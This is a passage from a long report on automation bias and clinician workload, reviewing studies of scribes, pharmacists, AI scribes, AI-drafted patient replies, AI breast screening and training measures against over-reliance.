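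A simulation of outpatient chemotherapy found a much stronger effect. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* reports that nurses made significantly more errors when interrupted. Of 18 interrupted nurses, 16 made a mistake checking the volume of a drug in a syringe. The researchers then worked with staff to design measures against such errors. With these in place, 11 of 19 nurses made the same mistake, and the share who made a mistake programming a pump fell from 94% to 58%. The nurses were still interrupted in the second round, so it may be possible to make checks more resistant to interruptions that a ward cannot prevent, although more than half of the nurses still made each mistake.

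Changes to the workplace may also help. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* found that nurses often kept handling medication while dealing with an interruption, and that about half of the interruptions happened where they prepared drugs. It cites a study in which separate preparation rooms reduced interruptions and gave nurses more uninterrupted time. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a systematic review, describes a combination of measures that cut interruptions from 17 to 9 per medication round.

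These results do not show whether quieter medication rounds would reduce automation bias, because Berdot and colleagues counted an error when the drug a nurse gave differed from the prescription. By that definition, the nurse who injected 100 units of insulin because that was the dose in the electronic record would have made no error. A study of automation bias would need to compare what the nurse gave with what the patient needed.

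### Pharmacists in intensive care

Patients in intensive care receive about twice as many drugs as other patients, according to *The roles and patterns of critical care pharmacists*. The review gives a median of 106 medication errors per 1,000 patient days across earlier studies, or roughly one error per patient every nine days. The estimates range from about 1 to 947, so the figure depends heavily on how researchers define and look for errors.

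Several studies suggest that pharmacists on the unit prevent some adverse drug events, meaning harm from medication. Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues (2010), in *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, found fewer prescribing errors and less related harm when a hospital pharmacist worked with the team. Research cited in ICU Management & Practice (2024) found that having a pharmacist join ward rounds and review patients' drugs reduced adverse drug events by nearly 70% and the odds of death by 20%.

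The University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus describes a 2025 study of more than 10,000 intensive care cases. Patients who received more drug management from pharmacists were less likely to die and had shorter stays, even after the study accounted for how sick they were. This does not prove that the pharmacists saved lives. For example, patients who die within hours leave pharmacists little time to manage their drugs, which could make it look as if less attention from pharmacists led to the deaths.

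These results for pharmacists are weaker evidence for the staffing proposal than they appear, because reviewing a critically ill patient's drugs is not a noncritical task. Pharmacists also have more training in this work than doctors or nurses, so the benefit could come entirely from their expertise, even if doctors gain no time. A pharmacy technician who prepares drugs or collects a patient's medication history might save doctors and nurses as much time without having the same expertise, so the results need not apply to technicians.

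The published findings cover prescribing errors, harm and deaths, and do not show whether doctors relied less on software. If a doctor accepted a wrong recommendation, a pharmacist could prevent the harm by questioning the order, even if the doctor continued to rely on the software as much as before.

Pharmacists can also become overloaded. An investigator on a study of 70 centres and over 30,000 patients told Drug Topics that, in preliminary results, deaths were more common and stays were longer when each pharmacist had too many patients. A hospital that gives doctors' tasks to already busy pharmacists may only shift the overload from one group to the other.

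### The cost of supervision and handover

Instructions and follow-up take time, which may help to explain why most nurses in the Dutch intensive care units with care assistants said they gained no time for complex care. Training also takes time, and in the Australian trial each scribe needed 3 to 16 shifts with a doctor to become competent. Doctors then had to edit and approve the scribes' notes. One scribe misheard most of a consultation over the noise of a machine delivering medication, and the doctor corrected the notes afterward.

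Stable teams could reduce this burden, because a nurse who works with the same assistant every week can give shorter instructions and learns which tasks need a second look. Zaranko and colleagues offer some indirect support. Extra shifts by the hospital's own registered nurses were associated with fewer deaths, but extra shifts by agency nurses with the same basic qualification were not. The researchers attribute some of a nurse's value to familiarity with the ward and colleagues. Seniority also seems to matter, since an additional senior nurse had about twice the effect of an additional junior one.

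The study does not show that stable teams would make delegation to assistants work, because it found no clear benefit from additional assistants. The Australian trial did not test stable pairs of doctors and scribes either, because allocating scribes at random kept such pairs from forming. The researchers acknowledge that this could have reduced the gains.

### Losing information from routine contact

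When an assistant washes a patient, the nurse loses a chance to notice a problem that the software missed. These lost chances could help explain why more patients died when wards had unusually many assistants, as Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues suggest.

Handing over clerical work can cause a similar problem. In one incident in the Australian trial, a scribe assigned a patient to a doctor on the computer without telling the doctor, so the patient had a long wait. The doctor would have known about the assignment if they had entered it themselves.

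A clear task list can limit the loss by specifying what the assistant must report and which tasks the nurse should keep, but it only covers signs its author thought of. An assistant who must report a pulse above 120 may not mention that the patient seems unusually quiet. Regular time at the bedside would give nurses a chance to notice such things themselves, though it uses some of the time delegation saved.

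Sometimes the other person adds information. In another incident, a mother under stress showed the doctor her child's uninjured arm or leg. The doctor could not see the triage notes at the bedside and ordered an X-ray of the wrong limb. The scribe had the notes on a computer and cancelled the order, and an X-ray of the other limb showed a fracture. The scribe could catch the mistake because they were in the room and using a different source from the doctor. An assistant who works elsewhere and only sends the nurse a completed form is less likely to catch such a mistake.

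### Moving over-reliance to someone with less training

Delegation may reduce a nurse's reliance on software but shift more of the work done with software to staff who are less able to question its output. The pharmacy worker in the Dilantin case was fairly new to the area. In the mammography and brain-scan experiments, the least experienced readers were the most likely to accept wrong advice. English nursing assistants can start work on probation with no formal training, although they must complete a certificate in basic care.

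One of the Australian scribes made an error of this kind. The scribe entered a follow-up appointment and believed it was booked because the computer accepted the entry. Scribes did not have permission to complete bookings. A regular clerk might have known this, but the scribe saw little on the screen to suggest that the booking was incomplete.

The clinician may then trust the assistant's work as readily as a computer's, and check it just as inattentively. In another incident, an emergency patient's record carried the placeholder name "John Doe". The scribe didn't know that someone had to replace it once the patient was identified. The doctor, whose check was supposed to catch such mistakes, approved the record without noticing. The scribe found the error later.

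Hospitals can limit what staff may do when they take over a clinician's tasks. For example, a clerk can bring up a drug reference for a nurse, while the nurse decides whether a warning applies to the patient. Training should cover the software's limits, such as not letting scribes complete a booking from their own accounts. The scribes in the trial were medical students or students preparing for medical school, so people with less medical knowledge may need more training.

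A task list works only if people follow it. Australian scribes could not legally order imaging, but one ordered an X-ray for the wrong patient before noticing the mistake. Risky tasks can also go to whoever is available, as with the neurological assessments in the Bogotá hospital, so a hospital needs enough nurses for its rules to be practical.

### Filling the freed time with more patients

Hospitals often delegate tasks so that each clinician can treat more patients. Walker and colleagues describe this as the aim of a scribe's role, and *Physician Productivity and Supervision* likewise counts time saved on documentation as time for new patients. Shorter waits can make this worthwhile, even though doctors then have more automated advice to check.

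The financial case for scribes shows why managers may prefer it. Walker and colleagues estimated these costs and savings for one hospital, in US dollars per hour of a scribe's work:

| Item | Amount per hour |
|---|---|
| Doctors' time saved by seeing more patients per hour | +$24.75 |
| Savings from shorter stays | +$26.91 |
| Scribe's pay | −$20.51 |
| Scribe's training | −$5.00 |
| Net saving | $26.15 |

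If doctors saw the same number of patients as before and used the time saved for checking, the hospital would lose the $24.75. The net saving would fall to $1.40 an hour, and could disappear if more careful consultations made patients' stays longer. The hospital would roughly break even on the scribe and gain time for checking, but it would give up nearly all of the expected profit.

The usual answer is protected time, where the hospital reserves some of the saved minutes for particular work. For example, it could keep appointments longer or limit how many patients a doctor sees with a scribe. The French trial suggests that announcing the protection is not enough, because people still interrupted nurses wearing vests that marked them as busy. Someone else has to cover the calls, and the schedule has to include time for the checks.

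A hospital could also split the gain between saving money and leaving doctors time for each patient. If doctors with scribes saw 1.22 patients an hour, halfway between the two rates in the trial, the hospital would still save about $14 an hour on the same assumptions. Doctors would have about 49 minutes for each patient, instead of 46 at the higher rate, plus any clerical time the scribe saved them.

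## Can software take the routine work instead?

Software can take over some routine work, but it produces notes, messages and alerts that someone must check. In randomised trials, AI systems that write up consultations saved clinicians at most about 20 minutes a day, and AI-drafted replies to patients have mostly saved no time. AI reduced work much more in a Swedish breast screening trial, because most scans needed one reader instead of two. None of these studies measured whether clinicians used the saved time to check other automated advice.

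### From doing the work to reviewing it

An ambient AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and approve. Nearly all major American health systems already use such scribes, according to *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026). Software is an obvious substitute when a hospital cannot hire enough clerks.

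An assistant who restocks a cupboard leaves the nurse almost nothing to check, but an AI scribe leaves the doctor a page of text about the patient to review. AHRQ describes this as a change in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer. It adds that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental effort, so clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit. Because a doctor saves the most time by approving every draft unread, a figure for minutes saved means little without some idea of how well people reviewed the drafts.

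AHRQ also warns about the generation effect: people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. Doctors who use scribes may therefore remember less about their patients. That could make errors in the note harder to catch, because the doctor's memory of the visit may be the best independent source for checking it. The scribe that Sanmark and colleagues studied, for example, stores no audio, so the doctor cannot replay the conversation. A doctor who leaves 20 drafts until the evening has to check them after memories of the visits have begun to fade.

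### How much time do AI scribes save?

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual note-writing. Over two months, the Nabla group's average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's press release, *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The comparison group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so the scribe itself saved about 23 seconds per note, or less than 8 minutes a day for a doctor writing 20 notes. DAX made no significant difference to time per note.

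These averages include many notes that doctors wrote without help, because they used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds on each note it drafted. Burnout scores improved by about 7% with each scribe compared with usual practice, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report a larger saving among 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system. The clinicians started using a scribe in three waves, in random order. They spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, but professional fulfilment did not significantly increase, according to the researchers' conclusion quoted in Consultant360. Work outside normal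 hours did not clearly fall either once the researchers removed extreme values from the data.

The Wisconsin clinicians used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes, which may explain much of the difference between the trials. An observational study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions also linked heavier use to larger time savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours. The reduction was three times as large among those who used a scribe in more than half of their visits, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, but only 32% of adopters used one that often. These clinicians chose how often to use scribes, so the heaviest users may have been those whose visits suited the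 software best.

Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* describes a study that directly compared the two kinds of scribe across more than 198,000 emergency department visits. Human scribes saved doctors about 3.3 minutes per note, while AI scribes saved 1.6 minutes and produced longer notes. Unlike the human scribes in the Australian trial, neither kind increased the number of patients doctors saw per hour, so the saved time may have remained available for other work. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI scribes at another emergency department saved about 23 minutes over an eight-hour shift with 20 patients.

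Clinicians tend to overestimate how much time AI scribes save them. In the pilot study *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most participants reported saving hours a week on work outside clinic hours alone. A hospital that planned extra checks around the reported savings would give staff more work than they had time for.

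The overall evidence is also less certain than the individual results suggest. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled studies of documentation time and estimated that scribes reduce it, but the margin of error ran from a large reduction to a moderate increase. Two products dominate the studies, so the results may not apply to other products.

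### How many errors get into the notes?

Doctors in the trial by Lukac and colleagues said the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the frequency at 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla. The most common problems were missing information and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. These ratings only reflect errors that doctors noticed, so a doctor who barely read the drafts would have reported very few.

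Afshar and Baumann's team used a language model to score 7,966 notes, which avoids this problem, but someone has to check the model's scoring. The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.97 for how well they brought information together. These averages do not show how many notes contained an error that could harm a patient.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic where a scribe made some errors that any reader would notice. It turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", meaning plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Another draft advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer. A hurried cardiologist could easily sign that draft because the sentence reads like ordinary medical advice.

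Missing information is even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *For the record*, a review of this technology, makes the same point. It also cites evidence that human checking reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But checking takes time. In simulations that the review describes, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, about as long as the doctors in the trial by Lukac and colleagues had spent on a whole note before they had a scribe.

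### How carefully do clinicians review the notes?

Sanmark and colleagues analysed the largest set of data on editing, 376,596 notes from a Swedish healthcare provider. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the scribe, but the one who did the statistics does not. Clinicians made no recorded edits to 138,196 notes, about 37%. For the notes they edited, the median time between the first and last edit was 93 seconds.

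Clinicians did not necessarily approve all of those notes without reading them. The system requires a review period before anyone can transfer a note to the patient's record. Some clinicians may have read a draft carefully and agreed with every word, while others may have edited it after transferring it, or discarded it and started again. The researchers did not have the data to distinguish these cases. Similarly, Lukac and colleagues could not verify edits that doctors in their trial made after transferring a note.

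The editing time is also a poor measure of review. It leaves out reading before the first edit but includes interruptions between edits. A doctor might spend two minutes improving the style of a note without checking the dose of a drug.

Clinicians left about the same proportion of notes unedited after the first two months as during them. This is mildly reassuring, because the proportion should have risen if they had grown complacent with experience. Editing time did not fall either. To find out whether clinicians still noticed errors, researchers would have to take notes with known errors and count how many the clinicians corrected.

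### Do drafted replies save time?

Many hospitals let patients message their doctors online, and some now use AI to draft the answers. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who could start each reply from an AI draft or a blank page. The table compares replies that kept a substantial part of the draft with those that started blank. The figures are medians, so the first two rows do not add up to the third.

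| Stage | Blank page | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing or editing the reply | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

When clinicians used a draft, they spent 14 fewer seconds writing and 19 more seconds reading. The difference in total time was negligible and could have been due to chance. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages they answered with one may have been easier or harder than the rest. Replies based on drafts were longer, at 54 words instead of 34, which patients may or may not prefer.

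Other studies have had mostly similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them and did not consistently save time. Many still felt that the drafts reduced their burden, perhaps because editing is less tiring than writing from scratch.

A draft can also slow a doctor down. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. The researchers measured how much doctors would need to edit the drafts, but have not yet measured how long the editing would take. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to change less than 30% of the content. The team's paper, *How Much Would a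 Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), argues that the software has to adapt to individual clinicians because their preferences vary so much.

*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) points out that a draft reply to a cancer patient may need a lot of checking even if it needs little editing. A clinician may still have to look up test results, scans, drugs and radiation treatment before sending the reply unchanged.

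In one of the Dartmouth examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. Her doctor deleted this and asked if she could be pregnant. A doctor who only proofread the draft for false statements might have found none and sent it.

### Do clinicians send drafts that contain errors?

An experiment at an Indian eye hospital suggests that when clinicians revise AI drafts, they leave in advice they would not have given themselves. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft directly, and a third told the AI what to change.

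The surgeons who edited directly left 110 of the 144 drafts untouched. One draft told patients they could wash their hair in the bath after a week. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but left it because it was "not completely wrong". Like the nurse at the dispensing cabinet, he had noticed the difference, so more time to find it would not have helped. Another surgeon worried that the AI's answers were changing how they thought.

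The surgeons did correct some serious errors. One draft said that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and one participant changed this to say that they do. Another draft told patients to eat nothing for six hours beforehand, when two hours is enough.

Direct editing took an average of 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 seconds for writing from scratch. Nearly all of this saving came from drafts that surgeons left unchanged, since they took about 50 seconds when they changed something. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft, which is enough to read some 60 words once but not to look anything up.

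Despite this, other surgeons who rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them found fewer harmful ones when AI was involved. They gave 14 harmful ratings to answers written from scratch, 7 to directly edited drafts and 5 to drafts revised by instruction. The answers written from scratch were much shorter, and some left out too much. AI drafts can therefore improve answers overall despite automation bias, and a hospital would have to decide whether the improvement justifies the occasional uncorrected error. No real patients received these replies, so the surgeons who edited the drafts may have checked them less carefully than they would have at work.

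The drafts in the Dutch and Indian studies came from models that are now old. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes another early test, in which 7% of drafts would have been unsafe if sent unedited. Newer models probably make fewer errors, so clinicians should spend less time correcting drafts. Reading time will not fall unless clinicians decide to read less, and the flight simulations suggest they will be worse at noticing errors when errors are rare.

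### Removing a reading in breast screening

The best evidence that AI can reduce work without worsening results comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In standard European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software scored each woman's risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The radiologists could also see what the software had marked as suspicious.

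Interim results showed that this cut the reading workload by 44%. If every woman in the comparison group had two readings, women in the AI group averaged about 1.1. In the full results, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were found between screening rounds. False alarms did not increase.

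The saving was much larger here than with the scribes because the software removed a step that a person would otherwise have done, while the scribes gave doctors a new document to read for every patient. But the software did not give radiologists more time for each mammogram. A screening service could use the saved hours for slower reading, or it could screen more women or employ fewer radiologists.

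The trial also measured the result of the whole screening process, so it cannot show how often radiologists followed the software when it was wrong. Better overall detection can hide a lot of automation bias. Suppose the software marks 90 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists find 85% of those but only four of the ten it misses. They would find 80.5% of all the cancers, the same as in the trial, even if they could have found seven of those ten without the software. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and the eye-tracking study of British readers both suggest that such losses occur. The overall gain matters more for the women being screened, but a service could find even more cancers if it prevented these losses.

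### What intensive care staff hope for

In intensive care, hopes for AI go well beyond paperwork. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2025) drew on interviews with 12 senior staff from six Swiss units and observations of 30 shifts. A head nurse said the work could feel like being "tethered to your patient's bed all day long". The head of nursing education hoped that nurses could one day consult an AI and act at once instead of waiting for a doctor's approval.

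Bienefeld and colleagues expect the greatest relief from automating documentation and monitoring patient data. If software monitored the data and warned of complications early, nurses could leave the bedside for a while. These are predictions about future systems, and the study did not measure time saved.

Monitoring a critically ill patient is a critical task, however, and handing it to software can lead to omission errors. A nurse who has left the bedside because no alarm has sounded cannot see that the patient looks worse. Bienefeld and colleagues recognise that staff who only supervise automation can end up "out of the loop". They also warn that inexperienced staff may never learn enough to judge the AI's output.

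Documentation carries less risk, but software could also take over some work that staff value. One head physician described diagnosis as detective work that makes the job rewarding. If AI did most of it and left the doctor to approve the answer, the doctor would get less practice at the reasoning needed to spot a mistake.

### When decision support adds work

Modi (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that clinical decision support often adds tasks without removing any. When software flags a patient as high risk, the clinician may have to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even if they already know how ill the patient is. Modi calls this "verification work" and says some hospital staff face dozens of alerts per shift. Twenty-four alerts at one minute each would take more time than the Wisconsin clinicians saved on their notes.

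Some of this work, such as clicking to acknowledge an alert, verifies nothing and takes time that a clinician could have spent examining the patient.

The paperwork can even encourage automation bias. In some hospitals, clinicians have to explain why they rejected the software's advice but not why they accepted it. Accepting wrong advice is then quicker and feels safer, even if the clinician doubts it. Extra time would make the quicker option less tempting, but accepting the advice would still feel safer.

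Modi proposes redesigning the work before introducing the software, by mapping each step and removing tasks that the software makes unnecessary. He bases this argument on other people's studies and does not test such a redesign. The reasoning still seems sound, because a tool that adds a task and removes none can save time only if it makes the remaining tasks faster.

### When does automation leave less to check?

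A simple budget shows whether automating a task frees any time:

net minutes saved = minutes to do the task by hand − minutes to review the output − minutes to correct it

Suppose a doctor writes 20 notes a day and needs 4.5 minutes to write each one by hand. With a scribe, the doctor spends an average of 1.5 minutes correcting each note. The review times in the table are invented.

| How the doctor reviews each draft | Minutes of review | Minutes saved per note | Minutes saved per day |
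|---|---|---|---|
| Skims it | 0.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Reads all of it | 1.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Reads all of it and checks drugs and test results | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The doctor who checks most thoroughly saves no time, while the one who skims would probably save more than 50 minutes, because someone who notices fewer errors has fewer to correct. Part of the time saved in a trial could therefore come from checks that clinicians skipped.

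Automation frees time without this loss only if checking the output is much quicker than doing the task. Bookings and supply orders can usually be checked at a glance, but checking a computer's interpretation of an electrocardiogram is not much quicker than interpreting the electrocardiogram unaided.

When checking is slow, a hospital can still save time if it doesn't have to check every item. In the Swedish trial, the evidence from thousands of women was good enough to justify dropping most second readings. A hospital could similarly check only a sample of low-risk messages, such as replies about opening hours, if a mistake would do little harm or someone would catch it later. It would have to keep sampling because the software can change. Afshar and Baumann point out that a vendor can update a scribe without telling the hospital, so a scribe that clinicians learned to trust in week 2 may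 work differently in week 15.

Even then, the hospital has to let clinicians keep the time saved. At the University of Wisconsin's health system, the number of clinicians with virtual scribes, who are usually people working remotely, fell from 250 to 35 as AI scribes spread, and costs fell by $4.4 million. But a doctor who switches from a human scribe to software may end up with less time than before. In the emergency department comparison, human scribes saved about twice as many minutes per note as software did.

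## Do other measures work better, and how much work do they add?

In experiments, letting people see the system fail before they depend on it has reduced over-reliance fairly clearly, as has making them commit to an answer before they see its advice. Telling people to check, or reminding them that they are responsible, has had weak or inconsistent effects. In the best-known crew experiment, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. Most of the measures that work make people check more or think for longer. Busy staff lack the time for this, so a lighter workload may be what makes these measures practical.

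### Training in which the system fails

Varying the software's reliability improved monitoring in the flight simulations, and training can safely give staff a similar experience of failure. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested such training with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, and they also had two small side tasks.

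In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students and warned all of them that the diagnostic aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training. In the 100-minute test that followed, it missed two faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

When the aid missed its first fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. At the next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students seem to have learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

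The training did not reduce commission errors. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system more often when no alarm was showing. People seem to become suspicious only of the function they have seen fail. A nurse who has seen a sepsis alarm miss a patient may watch for other missed patients without questioning a recommended dose, so training should include both missed alarms and wrong recommendations.

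This vigilance took effort. While the aid showed no alarm, students who had seen misses requested information about 19 times a minute, roughly a third more than the others, who requested it about 14 times. Each request was a mouse click in the simulator, but on a ward it could mean opening another record or walking to the bedside.

A later experiment found that seeing automation fail reduced automation bias, with little sign of added work. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students use a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis near the start. At the end, it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure followed this one, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Among those who worked longest, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to check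 each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. The extra checking did not take them significantly longer.

These students had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had passed a test. Even those who had seen no failure checked nearly everything. Clinicians who check much less would probably need to add more time than the students did to reach the same standard. The second failure came within a few hours of the first, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last for weeks.

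More checking would not have prevented all of the errors either. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading they needed. Four of those five seem to have looked without taking in what they saw, like many of the medical students in the prescribing experiment.

Seeing failures can also make people trust a system too little. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments. In one, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Clinicians in Cabitza and colleagues' simulations already ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, so a course that showed them only failures could do harm. Training should also include cases in which the software is right and they are likely to be wrong.

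The Berlin experiments used simulated aids that predate today's AI, and medical schools are only starting to build similar exercises around chatbots. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. The paper notes that research on AI's risks at this stage of training is still limited.

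### Warnings and general training

Warnings are cheaper than simulated failures but seem to do less. In an experiment that Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes, 144 students flew simple simulated flights, either alone or in pairs. An automated aid announced events and told them what to do. It missed six events and gave six wrong instructions, while the gauges and map on the same screen were always right. The students received one of three kinds of training:

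| What the researchers told the students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the students who had learned about the errors did significantly better. Their training cut commission errors by about a third, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Showing half of the students the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference.

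None of the training reduced omission errors. This may be because an on-screen instruction prompts people to check it, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the automation missed. To catch those events, the students had to keep scanning the gauges and map while steering by hand.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits Skitka's results if "prevent" means eliminate, but a hospital might still welcome a reduction of a third.

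A specific warning may work better than an order to check. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more than those who had received only general information. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. In the Berlin experiment, however, 80% of the students who relied on the automated system overlooked the first fault it missed, despite a warning.

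Longer courses do not fully protect doctors from automation bias. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

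Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors affected scores only on the other three, the difference on those was about 28 points.

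The trial shows that a lot of automation bias can remain after training, even when people have time. The doctors in the trial had 75 minutes for six cases and no other patients to look after. The trial cannot measure how much the course helped, because all of the doctors had taken it. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Doctors might be less prepared for an error from a newer model, because it would make fewer of them.

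A little knowledge of AI may increase over-reliance. In a study that Romeo and Conti describe, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, while those with moderate knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much. People with extensive knowledge had the best balance between avoidance and over-reliance. A short course could therefore lead some clinicians who now distrust AI to rely on it too much.

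Training mostly takes time once rather than with every patient. Twenty hours of training takes each doctor about two and a half working days, during which someone else has to see their patients.

### Making people accountable

If people check less because they feel the machine shares the responsibility, making them accountable should help. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The link was fairly strong for commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66 among 39 students.

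Trying to make people feel responsible has had mixed results. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. But in their own study, telling participants that they were responsible for choosing the right applicant did not increase checking.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested accountability with professional pilots in a flight simulator. Accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

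Clinicians, like pilots, already know that mistakes can harm people and end careers, so reminding them may add little. A reminder takes almost no time, but it can prevent errors only by getting them to check more. If a nurse takes it seriously but has no time for more checks, it only adds worry.

If a hospital makes clinicians justify rejecting the software's advice but not accepting it, dropping that rule could do more good and would also save time.

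### Changing how the advice looks

According to Kupfer and colleagues, Goddard's review found that giving a recommendation a dominant position on the screen can affect how much people rely on it. Moving it to the side adds no work for the clinician, but it makes good advice easier to miss.

Showing more of the underlying data is less clearly useful. In the hiring experiment, people who saw more detail spent longer on that part of the dashboard than people who saw highly summarised data. Romeo and Conti report that the summaries reduced checking but did not make people's choices worse, so the extra detail took time without an obvious benefit.

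A more promising approach is to show clinicians where checking is most likely to catch an error. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation, which averaged ratings from three language models of different families.

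Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different models and tested different things. The doctors received both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped.

The traffic light could save time by reducing how much advice a nurse checks. As an invented example, suppose a nurse receives 20 pieces of advice per shift, one of which is wrong, and each check takes two minutes. Checking everything would take 40 minutes. If a red light appears on 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, the nurse would see about 2.7 red lights per shift on average and could check them all in less than six minutes. This would catch four-fifths of the errors that checking everything would catch, in about a seventh of the time.

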